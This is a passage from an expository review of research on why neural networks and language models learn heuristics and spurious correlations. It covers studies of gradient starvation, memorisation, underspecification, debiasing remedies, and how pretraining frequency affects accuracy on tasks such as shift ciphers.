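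"Gradient Starvation" tests whether a network that becomes very confident on the basis of one feature stops learning others. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which limits that confidence and so keeps up the training signal for the other features. The experiment used Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. The colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data.

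| Training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test | Test with the digits removed, colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Penalty on large outputs | 70.0% | 68.4% | 9.4% |

The last column shows that both networks had learned the colour, but the network with the new penalty had also learned enough about shape for it to outweigh colour in its predictions. So the training data did contain the information about shape, as gradient starvation would predict.

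However, Coloured MNIST alone is a poor test of starvation. Its designers gave a quarter of the digits the wrong label, so shape could predict at most 75% of the training labels, while colour predicted more. An ordinary network would therefore have used colour even if nothing had slowed its learning of shape. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose their settings with access to the test data, and describe the result only as a probe of the method. They got a similar improvement on hair colour in CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training set. Accuracy on that group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. This required four settings tuned separately for the two classes.

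Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest feature works equally well in training and in use, a network that ignores weaker features avoids fitting accidental patterns. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, learning chess would not improve its training performance, although every page contains the information needed to learn the game.

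### Memorising the exceptions

Under both explanations, the contradicting cases have a high loss. The networks in the 95% experiment removed most of this loss by fitting exceptions individually. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied how the ability to fit individual exceptions affects rare groups. A model is overparameterised if it has more than enough weights to fit every training example.

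"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" (Sagawa et al., 2020) tested models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds. To counter the imbalance in the data, the training gave each group the same total weight in the loss. This method is older and simpler than group-robust training, which directly reduces the loss on the worst group. Larger models did better on average but worse on the rarest groups. On CelebA, the error rate on the worst group was 25.6% for the smallest model and more than 60% for models large enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best large one. The large models made no errors on the rare examples in their training data, so what they learned from those examples did not carry over to new ones.

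Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models learn whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. They tested this on artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of which supported the heuristic. The heuristic's feature was almost free of noise, so a model that used it had to memorise only the 300 contradicting examples. The feature that defined the task was much noisier, and even the best possible rule based on it would get about 16% of examples wrong, leaving about 480 to memorise. The heuristic therefore required less memorisation, and large models used it. When half the examples contradicted the heuristic, using it would have required memorising 1,500, and large models then did better than small ones on the worst-performing group.

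This also explains why giving the rare groups extra weight didn't help. In the linear models that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, once a model can fit every example, training approaches the same solution whatever the weights. Discarding common examples does change the solution, because a model that uses the real rule then has fewer examples left to memorise. A large model trained on 3.4% of the CelebA data, balanced between the groups, had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

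Spare capacity cannot be the general cause of heuristics, though. Models of every size did badly on rare groups when Sagawa and colleagues gave those groups no extra weight in training. Small models had no room to memorise the exceptions, but they still relied on the heuristic because the exceptions were too few to outweigh its benefit. Model size made a difference only when the rare groups had much more weight.

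### When memorisation is necessary

If memorising exceptions lets a model keep a bad rule, preventing it might seem an obvious improvement. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this can make a model less accurate. He defined the memorisation of a training example as

P(correct on the example | trained with it) − P(correct on the example | trained without it).

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it was in the training set.

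His argument starts from the observation that large datasets have a long tail. A class such as "bird" contains many subpopulations, such as a particular species seen from below, and most of them are rare. In a training set of *n* examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of about 1/*n*, and future data will probably contain more of them, so memorising their labels improves accuracy. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever appear again. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorise both to get the useful ones right. For the same reason, it may have to memorise some examples with wrong labels.

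Feldman calculated how much accuracy a model loses by not fitting training examples from rare subpopulations. The calculation uses 50,000 subpopulations and *n* = 50,000 training examples, with the frequency of the *i*-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. If their labels can't be predicted from the other data, each one the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/*n* to its expected error rate. With ten classes, a model that guesses on these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when the best achievable error rate is about 15%.

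Experiments on image models support part of this theory. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated the effect of individual training examples and found that some memorised ones significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images, while others were outliers or mislabelled. The paper treats the useful examples as strong support for Feldman's theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, is more cautious, noting that memorising labels may make a model worse if many are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

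Feldman reaches a different conclusion from Sagawa and colleagues largely because they make different assumptions about how memorising one example affects a model's answers on others. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, a model memorises an example through noise unique to that example, so this doesn't change its answers on others. Feldman assumes that getting one member of a subpopulation right makes the model more likely to get the rest right. They also consider different exceptions. A photograph of a water bird on land contradicts the background heuristic, but a rule based on the bird itself would classify it correctly, so memorising the photograph is a poor substitute for learning that rule. Feldman's theory concerns examples whose labels no pattern in the rest of the data can predict, so memorisation may be the only option.

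A model can also combine memorised examples with more general knowledge. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by suggesting that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. This makes it harder to treat memorisation and generalisation as opposites.

### Many rules that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that training a model twice on the same data can lead to large differences in its mistakes. The explanations so far don't fully account for this, because they describe forces that push training towards a particular rule. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on an in-distribution test but behave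 differently elsewhere.

In a simple model of an epidemic, the number of infections initially grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long people stay infectious. The early data determine this difference, but not β or *D* individually. Many pairs of values therefore fit the data equally well, yet their predictions of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. The pair the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting point.

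Neural networks that score almost the same on ordinary pictures can vary much more on distorted ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

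D'Amour and colleagues also trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To measure the models' use of gender stereotypes, the researchers had them compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Evidently, models trained on the same data could do the task equally well while relying on gender to different degrees.

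D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the heuristic does improve accuracy on the training distribution. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous. A model trained on such pictures does better if it uses the marks, because they may reflect information that the picture lacks. More data of the same kind would not remove this advantage. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in regression between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, so some reliance can improve in-distribution performance.

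Underspecification explains well why the 100 BERT models trained on MNLI varied so widely in their HANS results. Chance does not explain why none of them learned the correct rule. Training must also have favoured the heuristic, and simplicity bias and gradient starvation could each explain this preference. However, an extreme simplicity bias would not predict such varied results from one dataset.

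Geirhos and colleagues had combined several of these ideas earlier in 2020 in their account of shortcut learning. As D'Amour and colleagues summarise it, seemingly arbitrary details of training, such as the optimisation method, can make certain rules easier to learn. On this view, the rule a model learns depends on both the data and the training procedure.

### Which of two features a classifier learns

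An experiment can separate the effect of simplicity from that of frequency by making two features predict the label equally well. Researchers studying feature strength did this in 2026 by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, to sort text into two classes, such as code containing Spanish text versus English prose. During training, both language and text type always predicted the correct class. The researchers then tested the classifier on English code and Spanish prose, where the two features point to different classes, and it sorted by language.

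They repeated this with 37 features, combined into 663 pairs. For each pair they measured how strongly the classifier favoured one feature on the conflicting examples, in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A single number for each feature predicted most of the results:

preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

Each feature can be given a strength, much like a chess player's rating, and the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one a model will rely on. Strengths calculated from the other pairs correctly predicted this for a new pair 92.4% of the time. The language of a passage and the use of "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters, were among the strongest features. Whether a passage contained lies and whether it gave harmful advice were among the weakest. Every feature was perfectly predictive in training, so differences in accuracy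 cannot explain this ranking.

A feature's strength also depends on how the model is trained. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the model's internal activations, leaving the model itself unchanged, and the resulting order of feature strength was only moderately similar to the order under fine-tuning (rank correlation 0.63). Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted the fine-tuned model towards it but had little effect on the linear classifiers. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, much as underspecification would predict. In about 40% of these near-ties, the model learned neither feature and gave the same answer to almost every input.

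The researchers also added contradicting cases to the training set, using one of the two conflicting combinations and labelling it by the weaker feature. The classifier then handled the other combination correctly for 69% of pairs, but consistently failed when the gap in strength was above about 12.7. In separate tests with smaller additions, the number of contradicting cases mattered more than their share of the training set. This is a little surprising, because only the share counts in the loss calculation, and it suggests that a modest number of well-chosen examples may help considerably even in a large dataset.

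These findings are preliminary. Other language models generated and labelled the test passages, and AI agents wrote much of the code. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but put the chance that their overall account was correct at about 80%. The order of the features was fairly similar in other models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 after fine-tuning.

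## Attempts to stop reliance on heuristics, from 2019

If a model relies on a heuristic because contradicting cases are rare, the obvious remedy is to add more of them to the training data. McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS-like pairs, but they first had to identify the heuristics and write templates for examples that contradicted them. From 2019, researchers looked for methods that required less prior knowledge of the heuristics, changing either the data or the training procedure. Larger pretrained models also did better on contradicting cases, although nobody had designed them to do so.

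### Rewriting and deleting examples

One approach is to have people edit existing examples until a different label is correct. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to do this for film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, and told them to make no unnecessary changes. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker replaced the entailed hypothesis "Students are indoors" with the contradiction "Students are on the soccer field".

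The method works because the workers leave unchanged the words that don't determine the label. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. Someone who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one has no reason to delete "horror", so in the combined data the word occurs about equally often with both labels and predicts neither. Nobody has to identify the heuristic first, but the workers have to know what makes a label correct. The project involved 713 workers and cost $10,778.

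The table gives BERT's accuracy on NLI after training on different data.

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Premise rewritten | Hypothesis rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and rewritten | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Models trained on the mixed set scored 4 points lower on ordinary pairs and 20 points higher on pairs with a new premise than models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Training on sixty times as many ordinary examples did not produce the same gain. The mixed data also had fewer clues to the label in the hypothesis alone, since a hypothesis-only model trained on them scored 44.0% on the original test pairs, down from 60.2% with ordinary training data.

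The rewritten test and training pairs came from the same editing process, so a model could have done well partly by learning how crowd workers edit. Reviews from other websites are a better check because nobody edited them. BERT trained on the mixed film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0% and 85.3% after training on the same number of original reviews. Nitish Joshi and He He later found, in work that *UNMASK* cites, that the benefit depends on the kind of edits people make.

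Deleting examples takes less work than rewriting them. In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues collected phrases from SNLI that tend to give away the label. They then removed the training examples that contained the strongest ones, about a third of the data. An older model, ESIM, then scored 70.9% on test items where such phrases point to a wrong label, up from 68.2% with all the data. On items where the phrases point to the right label, its score fell from 97.6% to 92.1%. Stricter deletion narrowed the gap between the two groups further, mostly by making the model worse on the easy items.

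### Contrast sets and adversarial collection

Small edits can also improve a test. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that dataset builders make slight changes to items from their test sets, usually so that the correct answer changes. Each original item and its variants form a contrast set. For a picture of two dogs facing each other, a true description might become false when "two" changes to "three" or "dogs" to "cats".

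Gardner and colleagues score a model by its consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it answers every item correctly. A model that ignores the edit and gives the same answer to two items with opposite labels gets 50% accuracy on them but zero consistency. Researchers have since scored current models this way.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets, which are edited versions of test items, for ten datasets. Leading models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. Writing about 1,000 edited items took roughly a week of one person's work. People building a contrast set don't need to know which heuristic a model uses, but they need a list of the abilities the dataset is supposed to test. A contrast set can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model has the right rule, because nobody can write every possible variant. Gardner and colleagues intended the items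 for testing, not training, so using them doesn't change the model.

For Adversarial NLI (ANLI, 2020), Yixin Nie and colleagues asked people to write hypotheses that a current model would label wrongly, and had others check the labels. They then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. This method requires no theory of what the model is doing wrong, because people find its weaknesses by trial and error. Gardner and colleagues avoided it for their own sets because it can tie the data to one model's failures.

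### Product-of-experts training

Christopher Clark, Mark Yatskar and Luke Zettlemoyer changed the training procedure instead, in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019). They first train a "bias model" that can use only the heuristic, for instance one that sees only how many words two sentences share. They then train the main model together with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

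P(label) ∝ P_bias(label) × P_main(label).

The training loss depends on this product, but only the main model's weights change. After training, the researchers discard the bias model.

Suppose 100 training pairs have full word overlap, and the premise entails the hypothesis in 95 of them. Before training, the main model gives each of the two labels a probability of 50%. As before, the push from each example is 1 minus the probability of its correct label. In ordinary training, the 95 entailment pairs push towards "entails" with a total of 95 × 0.5 = 47.5, and the other five push against it with 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the model quickly learns to predict entailment from overlap.

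If we add a bias model that gives "entails" a probability of 95% for every such pair, the product is also 95%, because the main model is undecided. The total push towards "entails" is 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the push away from it is 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. These cancel, so learning the overlap rule would not reduce the loss. The main model can still reduce the loss by learning something that separates the 95 pairs from the other five, such as who did what to whom. For the product to give the correct label a probability of 95% on a contradicting case, the main model has to give that label 99.7%.

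The pushes cancel only if the bias model's confidence is about right. If the bias model gave "entails" a probability of 99%, the pushes would be 0.95 toward entailment and 4.95 toward non-entailment, and the main model would start to learn another heuristic, that overlap means non-entailment. Researchers also have to know enough about the original heuristic to build a model that uses it and little else.

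### Training for the worst group

Instead of the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises

max over groups *g* of (average loss on group *g*).

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues developed group distributionally robust optimisation for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). The table applies both objectives to three invented models, with 95% of cases supporting the heuristic and 5% contradicting it.

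| Invented model | Loss, supporting | Loss, contradicting | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, 95% confident | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Real rule, 80% confident | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| No rule, 50% for each label | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The heuristic has a slightly lower average loss than a low-confidence version of the real rule, but its loss on the worst group is much higher, even compared with a model that has learned nothing.

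Group DRO's advantage disappears if a network can memorise the cases that contradict the heuristic, because its training loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data. The method also requires a group label for every training example, so someone has to know the heuristic and mark where it fails.

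*UNMASK* includes results for SCER, a 2026 method that combines a worst-group objective with a further penalty. Each group combined one of the three NLI labels with the presence or absence of negation. BERT's accuracy on its worst group, neutral pairs with a negation, rose from 62.1% to 73.9%, although that group contained only 87 test items.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier combines features from earlier layers into a score for each label. If a network has learned to detect both the bird and the background, for example, its error may lie only in how much weight the last layer gives each. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed freezing the rest of the network and retraining this layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This takes much less computation than training a whole network, but someone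 still has to label the groups in the small set.

The method works well on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or non-toxic. Models tend to associate mentions of identities, such as a religion, with toxicity. *UNMASK* groups the comments by which of eight identities they mention and whether they are toxic. With ordinary training, BERT classified 59.0% of comments correctly in its worst group. Retraining the last layer raised this to 71.8% but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%.

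The same method failed on NLI. It did not help BERT on HANS, and it lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9% on the groups defined by negation. With the settings Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended, three runs scored 52%, 72% and 80% on MNLI. The researchers suggest that the relevant patterns in NLI are spread across all three labels, so a new last layer on fixed features cannot correct them. BERT's features may also lack some of the necessary information, as Min and colleagues concluded for passives.

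### Pretraining and the few contradicting cases

Larger pretrained models had meanwhile improved on HANS without any of these methods. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They also tested the models on PAWS, a challenge set in which models decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. For example, "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" contain the same words but have different meanings. They trained the PAWS models on a large set of question pairs from Quora.

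| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT, smaller version | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT, larger version | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Tu and colleagues argue that these models do better on HANS because pretraining helps them learn from the few fine-tuning examples that contradict the heuristic, not because pretraining included similar sentences. They counted 727 pairs in MNLI that have full word overlap but no entailment, while McCoy and colleagues found 261. The counts may differ because the two groups split and compared words differently.

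To test the idea, Tu and colleagues deleted non-entailed training pairs, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored near 50% on HANS, no better than a model without pretraining. Deleting the same number of random examples did not lower accuracy. This is strong evidence that the models needed the high-overlap examples. However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap, so the deletion also removed many pairs with partial overlap and made the heuristic more accurate on the remaining data.

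A second experiment removed fewer examples. Fine-tuning BERT on several related datasets at once raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues deleted just 228 contradicting cases from the 364,000 Quora pairs, the score fell to 38.2%. Deleting 228 random pairs only lowered it to 44.3%, so most of the gain depended on the contradicting cases, which made up less than 0.1% of the Quora data.

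BERT also needed longer training to learn from these cases. Its accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers who stop training when the in-distribution score levels off may therefore stop too early. BERT's accuracy also rose on cases outside the training set that contradict the heuristic, so it was not just memorising individual exceptions the way the large image models of Sagawa and colleagues had. Tu and colleagues do not explain why pretrained models avoid this memorisation.

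A few examples that contradicted the heuristic were enough for models to do well on HANS, but not on PAWS. Models trained directly on HANS quickly reached 100% accuracy on its template sentences. Models trained directly on PAWS, where sentences are more than twice as long, struggled to reach 90% after nearly 12,000 examples.

Tu and colleagues criticise methods such as product-of-experts training for assuming that researchers know the heuristic beforehand. Pretraining avoids that assumption, but it can help a model learn from cases that contradict the heuristic only if the fine-tuning data contain them. About 85% of the 727 contradicting pairs involved lexical overlap. Fine-tuning on several datasets also helped BERT most with this type, raising its accuracy in HANS from 75.8% to 89.5% on overlap items, but only from 52.7% to 53.1% on subsequence items.

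### Predicting when a remedy will help

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposed a way to decide whether a remedy is worth trying. He fitted one linear classifier to a model's internal activations to predict the task label and another to predict the heuristic's feature. Each classifier has a direction, the combination of activations it uses. He measured how closely the directions align by

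|cos(*w*_task, *w*_heuristic)|,

which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. He then fine-tuned two models of about a billion weights on data in which 99% of examples supported a heuristic, with and without a penalty on this alignment.

In one test, nearly all negative film reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. The directions were partly aligned, and the penalty raised Llama's accuracy on normal text from 69.6% to 79.6%. In another test, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The alignment was already close to zero, and the penalty made no useful difference. The penalty also helped on MNLI pairs with high word overlap.

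These results need replication before anyone relies on them. The comparison of methods used only one random seed, and Singh does not explain why all four reported improvements, for two models on two tasks, are exactly 10.0 points. Low alignment also did not mean that the heuristic was harmless, since Llama's accuracy was still 14 points lower without the speaker labels than with them.

Singh also tested Just Train Twice, a method that requires no group labels. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. The method assumes that most of those examples contradict the heuristic. On the capital-letter data, Llama made only seven errors in 10,000 training examples, too few to learn much from, and the second model did slightly worse than a model trained the ordinary way.

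### Searching for heuristics automatically

*UNMASK* aimed to find heuristics without a person naming them. The researchers showed GPT-4o batches of training examples without labels and asked for superficial patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. One pattern is that more than half of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. They kept the patterns that were linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. To check whether a trained model used a pattern, they had GPT-4o edit it out of an example without changing the correct label, then measured how much the trained model's probabilities changed.

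Of the ten patterns kept for MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model measurably used the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it had one of the strongest links to a label. The test for this pattern had only 27 edited pairs, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The researchers used the patterns to build a bias model for product-of-experts training. The table gives accuracy on the contradicting cases in HANS, averaged over three seeds.

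| Model and training | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4% | 36.4% | 52.0% |

Product-of-experts training lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by only about a point, from 84.6% to 83.7%. The three runs scored 51%, 75% and 37% on the overlap cases. Even the best run scored below RoBERTa's average with ordinary training, so switching to a model with more pretraining helped more than product-of-experts training did. On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 55.7% on its worst group, below BERT's 59.0%.

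The main heuristics the search found on MNLI were word overlap, negation and sentence length, all of which researchers had already described. It cannot find heuristics based on topic or style, because nobody can express them as simple checks on the text.

### Effects beyond the named heuristics

None of these methods has been shown to remove reliance on heuristics in general, and even the named heuristics keep some influence. In *UNMASK*, editing a pattern out of an example changed BERT's probabilities about 40% as much after last-layer retraining as before it, and about half as much after product-of-experts training. Last-layer retraining reduced this measure of reliance the most but did not improve BERT's score on HANS.

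There is some evidence that a remedy for one heuristic can also reduce reliance on another. When the researchers replaced their ten patterns with ten single words, the bias model could no longer represent word overlap, but BERT still scored 40% on the contradicting overlap cases, compared with 51% for the ten patterns with the same seed. SCER, whose groups on NLI depended only on negation, raised the score on those cases to 36%. Accuracy on the supporting cases stayed above 97%, so BERT had not simply become more likely to answer "not entailed". However, the single-word result comes from one run, and SCER's scores varied by 17 points between seeds.

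ANLI is a broader test because it does not target a particular heuristic. After product-of-experts training, BERT scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9% on the three rounds, and RoBERTa scored 31.8%, 27.4% and 29.8%. Guessing among three labels would give about 33%. The scores are low partly because people wrote the items to fool similar models. The first round targeted BERT and the second RoBERTa, and each model scored lowest on the round that targeted its own type, which supports Gardner and colleagues' objection. The scores therefore exaggerate how badly these models would do on ordinary difficult pairs. Even so, a model that had learned to judge entailment by meaning should not score below chance on pairs that people had checked.

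## Pretraining frequency and accuracy, from 2022

Researchers trying to fix heuristic failures in NLI could count the cases in a model's fine-tuning data that contradicted a heuristic. This stopped being practical once developers trained models on much of the web and people used them without fine-tuning. "Rare" then came to mean rare in the pretraining corpus, and researchers began to ask whether models are more accurate on words, facts and tasks that occur there more often.

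A link between frequency and accuracy means little by itself, because common problems are often easier too. Small numbers, for example, appear in more texts than large ones and are simpler to multiply. Comparing a common problem with a rare one of similar difficulty is more informative. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often each number appears in its training text.

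### Numbers and facts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three models from EleutherAI, which had published the models' pretraining corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in it, then asked the models to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They measured the effect of frequency as

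performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J, the largest model at 6 billion weights, got 35.9% of the multiplications right, with a performance gap of 77.6 points. It was over 20 points more accurate when the first number was 24 than when it was 23. On addition, it scored 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the numbers counted as rare occurred millions of times in the Pile.

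The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J scored 99.6%. The model may have learned this rule, but Razeghi and colleagues note that they may also have counted the wrong terms. They make no causal claim about any of their results, since something other than frequency, such as the size of the numbers, could explain the correlation. Size cannot explain the difference in accuracy between 23 and 24, but it may account for part of the overall gap.

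Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention the entities in both a question and its answer. Models' ability to answer a question depended on how many such documents there were. Larger models were better at rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with few relevant documents. Letting a model look up documents when it answers reduced this dependence. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of this research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report that failures on rare knowledge persist, although larger models do better on average.

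This dependence is unsurprising for facts such as birthdays, which a model can only memorise because no rule derives them from a person's name. *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset of commonsense reasoning questions about little-known entities, was an attempt to extend the research beyond factual recall. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) had already tested inference with 108,000 statements generated from logical rules. GPT-4 was 21% worse at identifying incorrect statements among rare statements than among common ones. However, a statement counted as rare if a language model gave it a low probability, which might reflect the statement's complexity rather than a low count in a corpus.

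### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Frequency can also affect accuracy on a whole task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one of the usual conditions in each of 11 tasks that language models did well, while keeping the reasoning procedure the same. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned column addition as a general procedure only needs to change when it carries.

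Other tasks included running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, judging chess openings after the knights and bishops have swapped places, and finding chords on a guitar with altered tuning. Wu and colleagues did not claim that these conditions were absent from the training data. For instance, they included bases 8 and 16, which are fairly common, alongside the less common bases 9 and 11.

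A model might fail such a task because it has missed or ignored the new condition. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question that depends on the same condition. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that gives 20 as the number after 18 is applying the rule, at least superficially.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the changed conditions, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell even when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. They concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. People would probably make more mistakes in base 9 too, so lower accuracy alone does not show that a model lacks the general procedure.

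### A prediction from next-word training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the training objective and worked out which tasks should be hard. R. Thomas McCoy, who had led the HANS study, and his colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word of internet text becomes sensitive to how probable words are in such text. They expected this to affect accuracy even on tasks where a fixed procedure gives the only correct answer and probability should be irrelevant. They made three predictions:

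- **Task probability:** models do better on tasks that are common in the training text than on equally complex rare ones.
- **Output probability:** models do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.
- **Input probability:** models sometimes do better when the text they have to process is probable, but this effect is smaller.

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Anyone who can count back through the alphabet can decode any shift, but some shifts are far more common online than others. People use a shift of 13 in forums to hide spoilers, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is a natural choice for explaining the cipher.

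GPT-4 decoded 82% of shift-cipher sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. On every other shift it scored below 3%, although the prompt named the shift and gave an example. With a shift of 2 it scored 2%, and it decoded one message, "Well, if they don't come, so be it", as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". A shift of 2 requires more counting than a shift of 1 and less than a shift of 3, so difficulty cannot explain the low score. Frequency does not fully explain the results either, because 13 was by far the most common shift in C4, a public collection of web text, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4.

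They found the same pattern on other pairs of tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | The same, with the invented ending "-uv" | 13% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
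| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The test of output probability used 100 sentences from a news site, a second set in which a language model had replaced some words with unlikely ones, and a third set made by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences when each letter had been shifted 13 places, but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to put reversed sentences back in order, it got 97% of the news sentences right and 53% of the shuffled ones.

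McCoy and colleagues explain this effect with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well the input fits a possible answer, and the second measures how probable that answer is as text. In a cipher, only one answer fits, so the first factor should be zero for all others and the second should not matter. But if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, the first factor is above zero for several answers, and the second influences which one the model produces.

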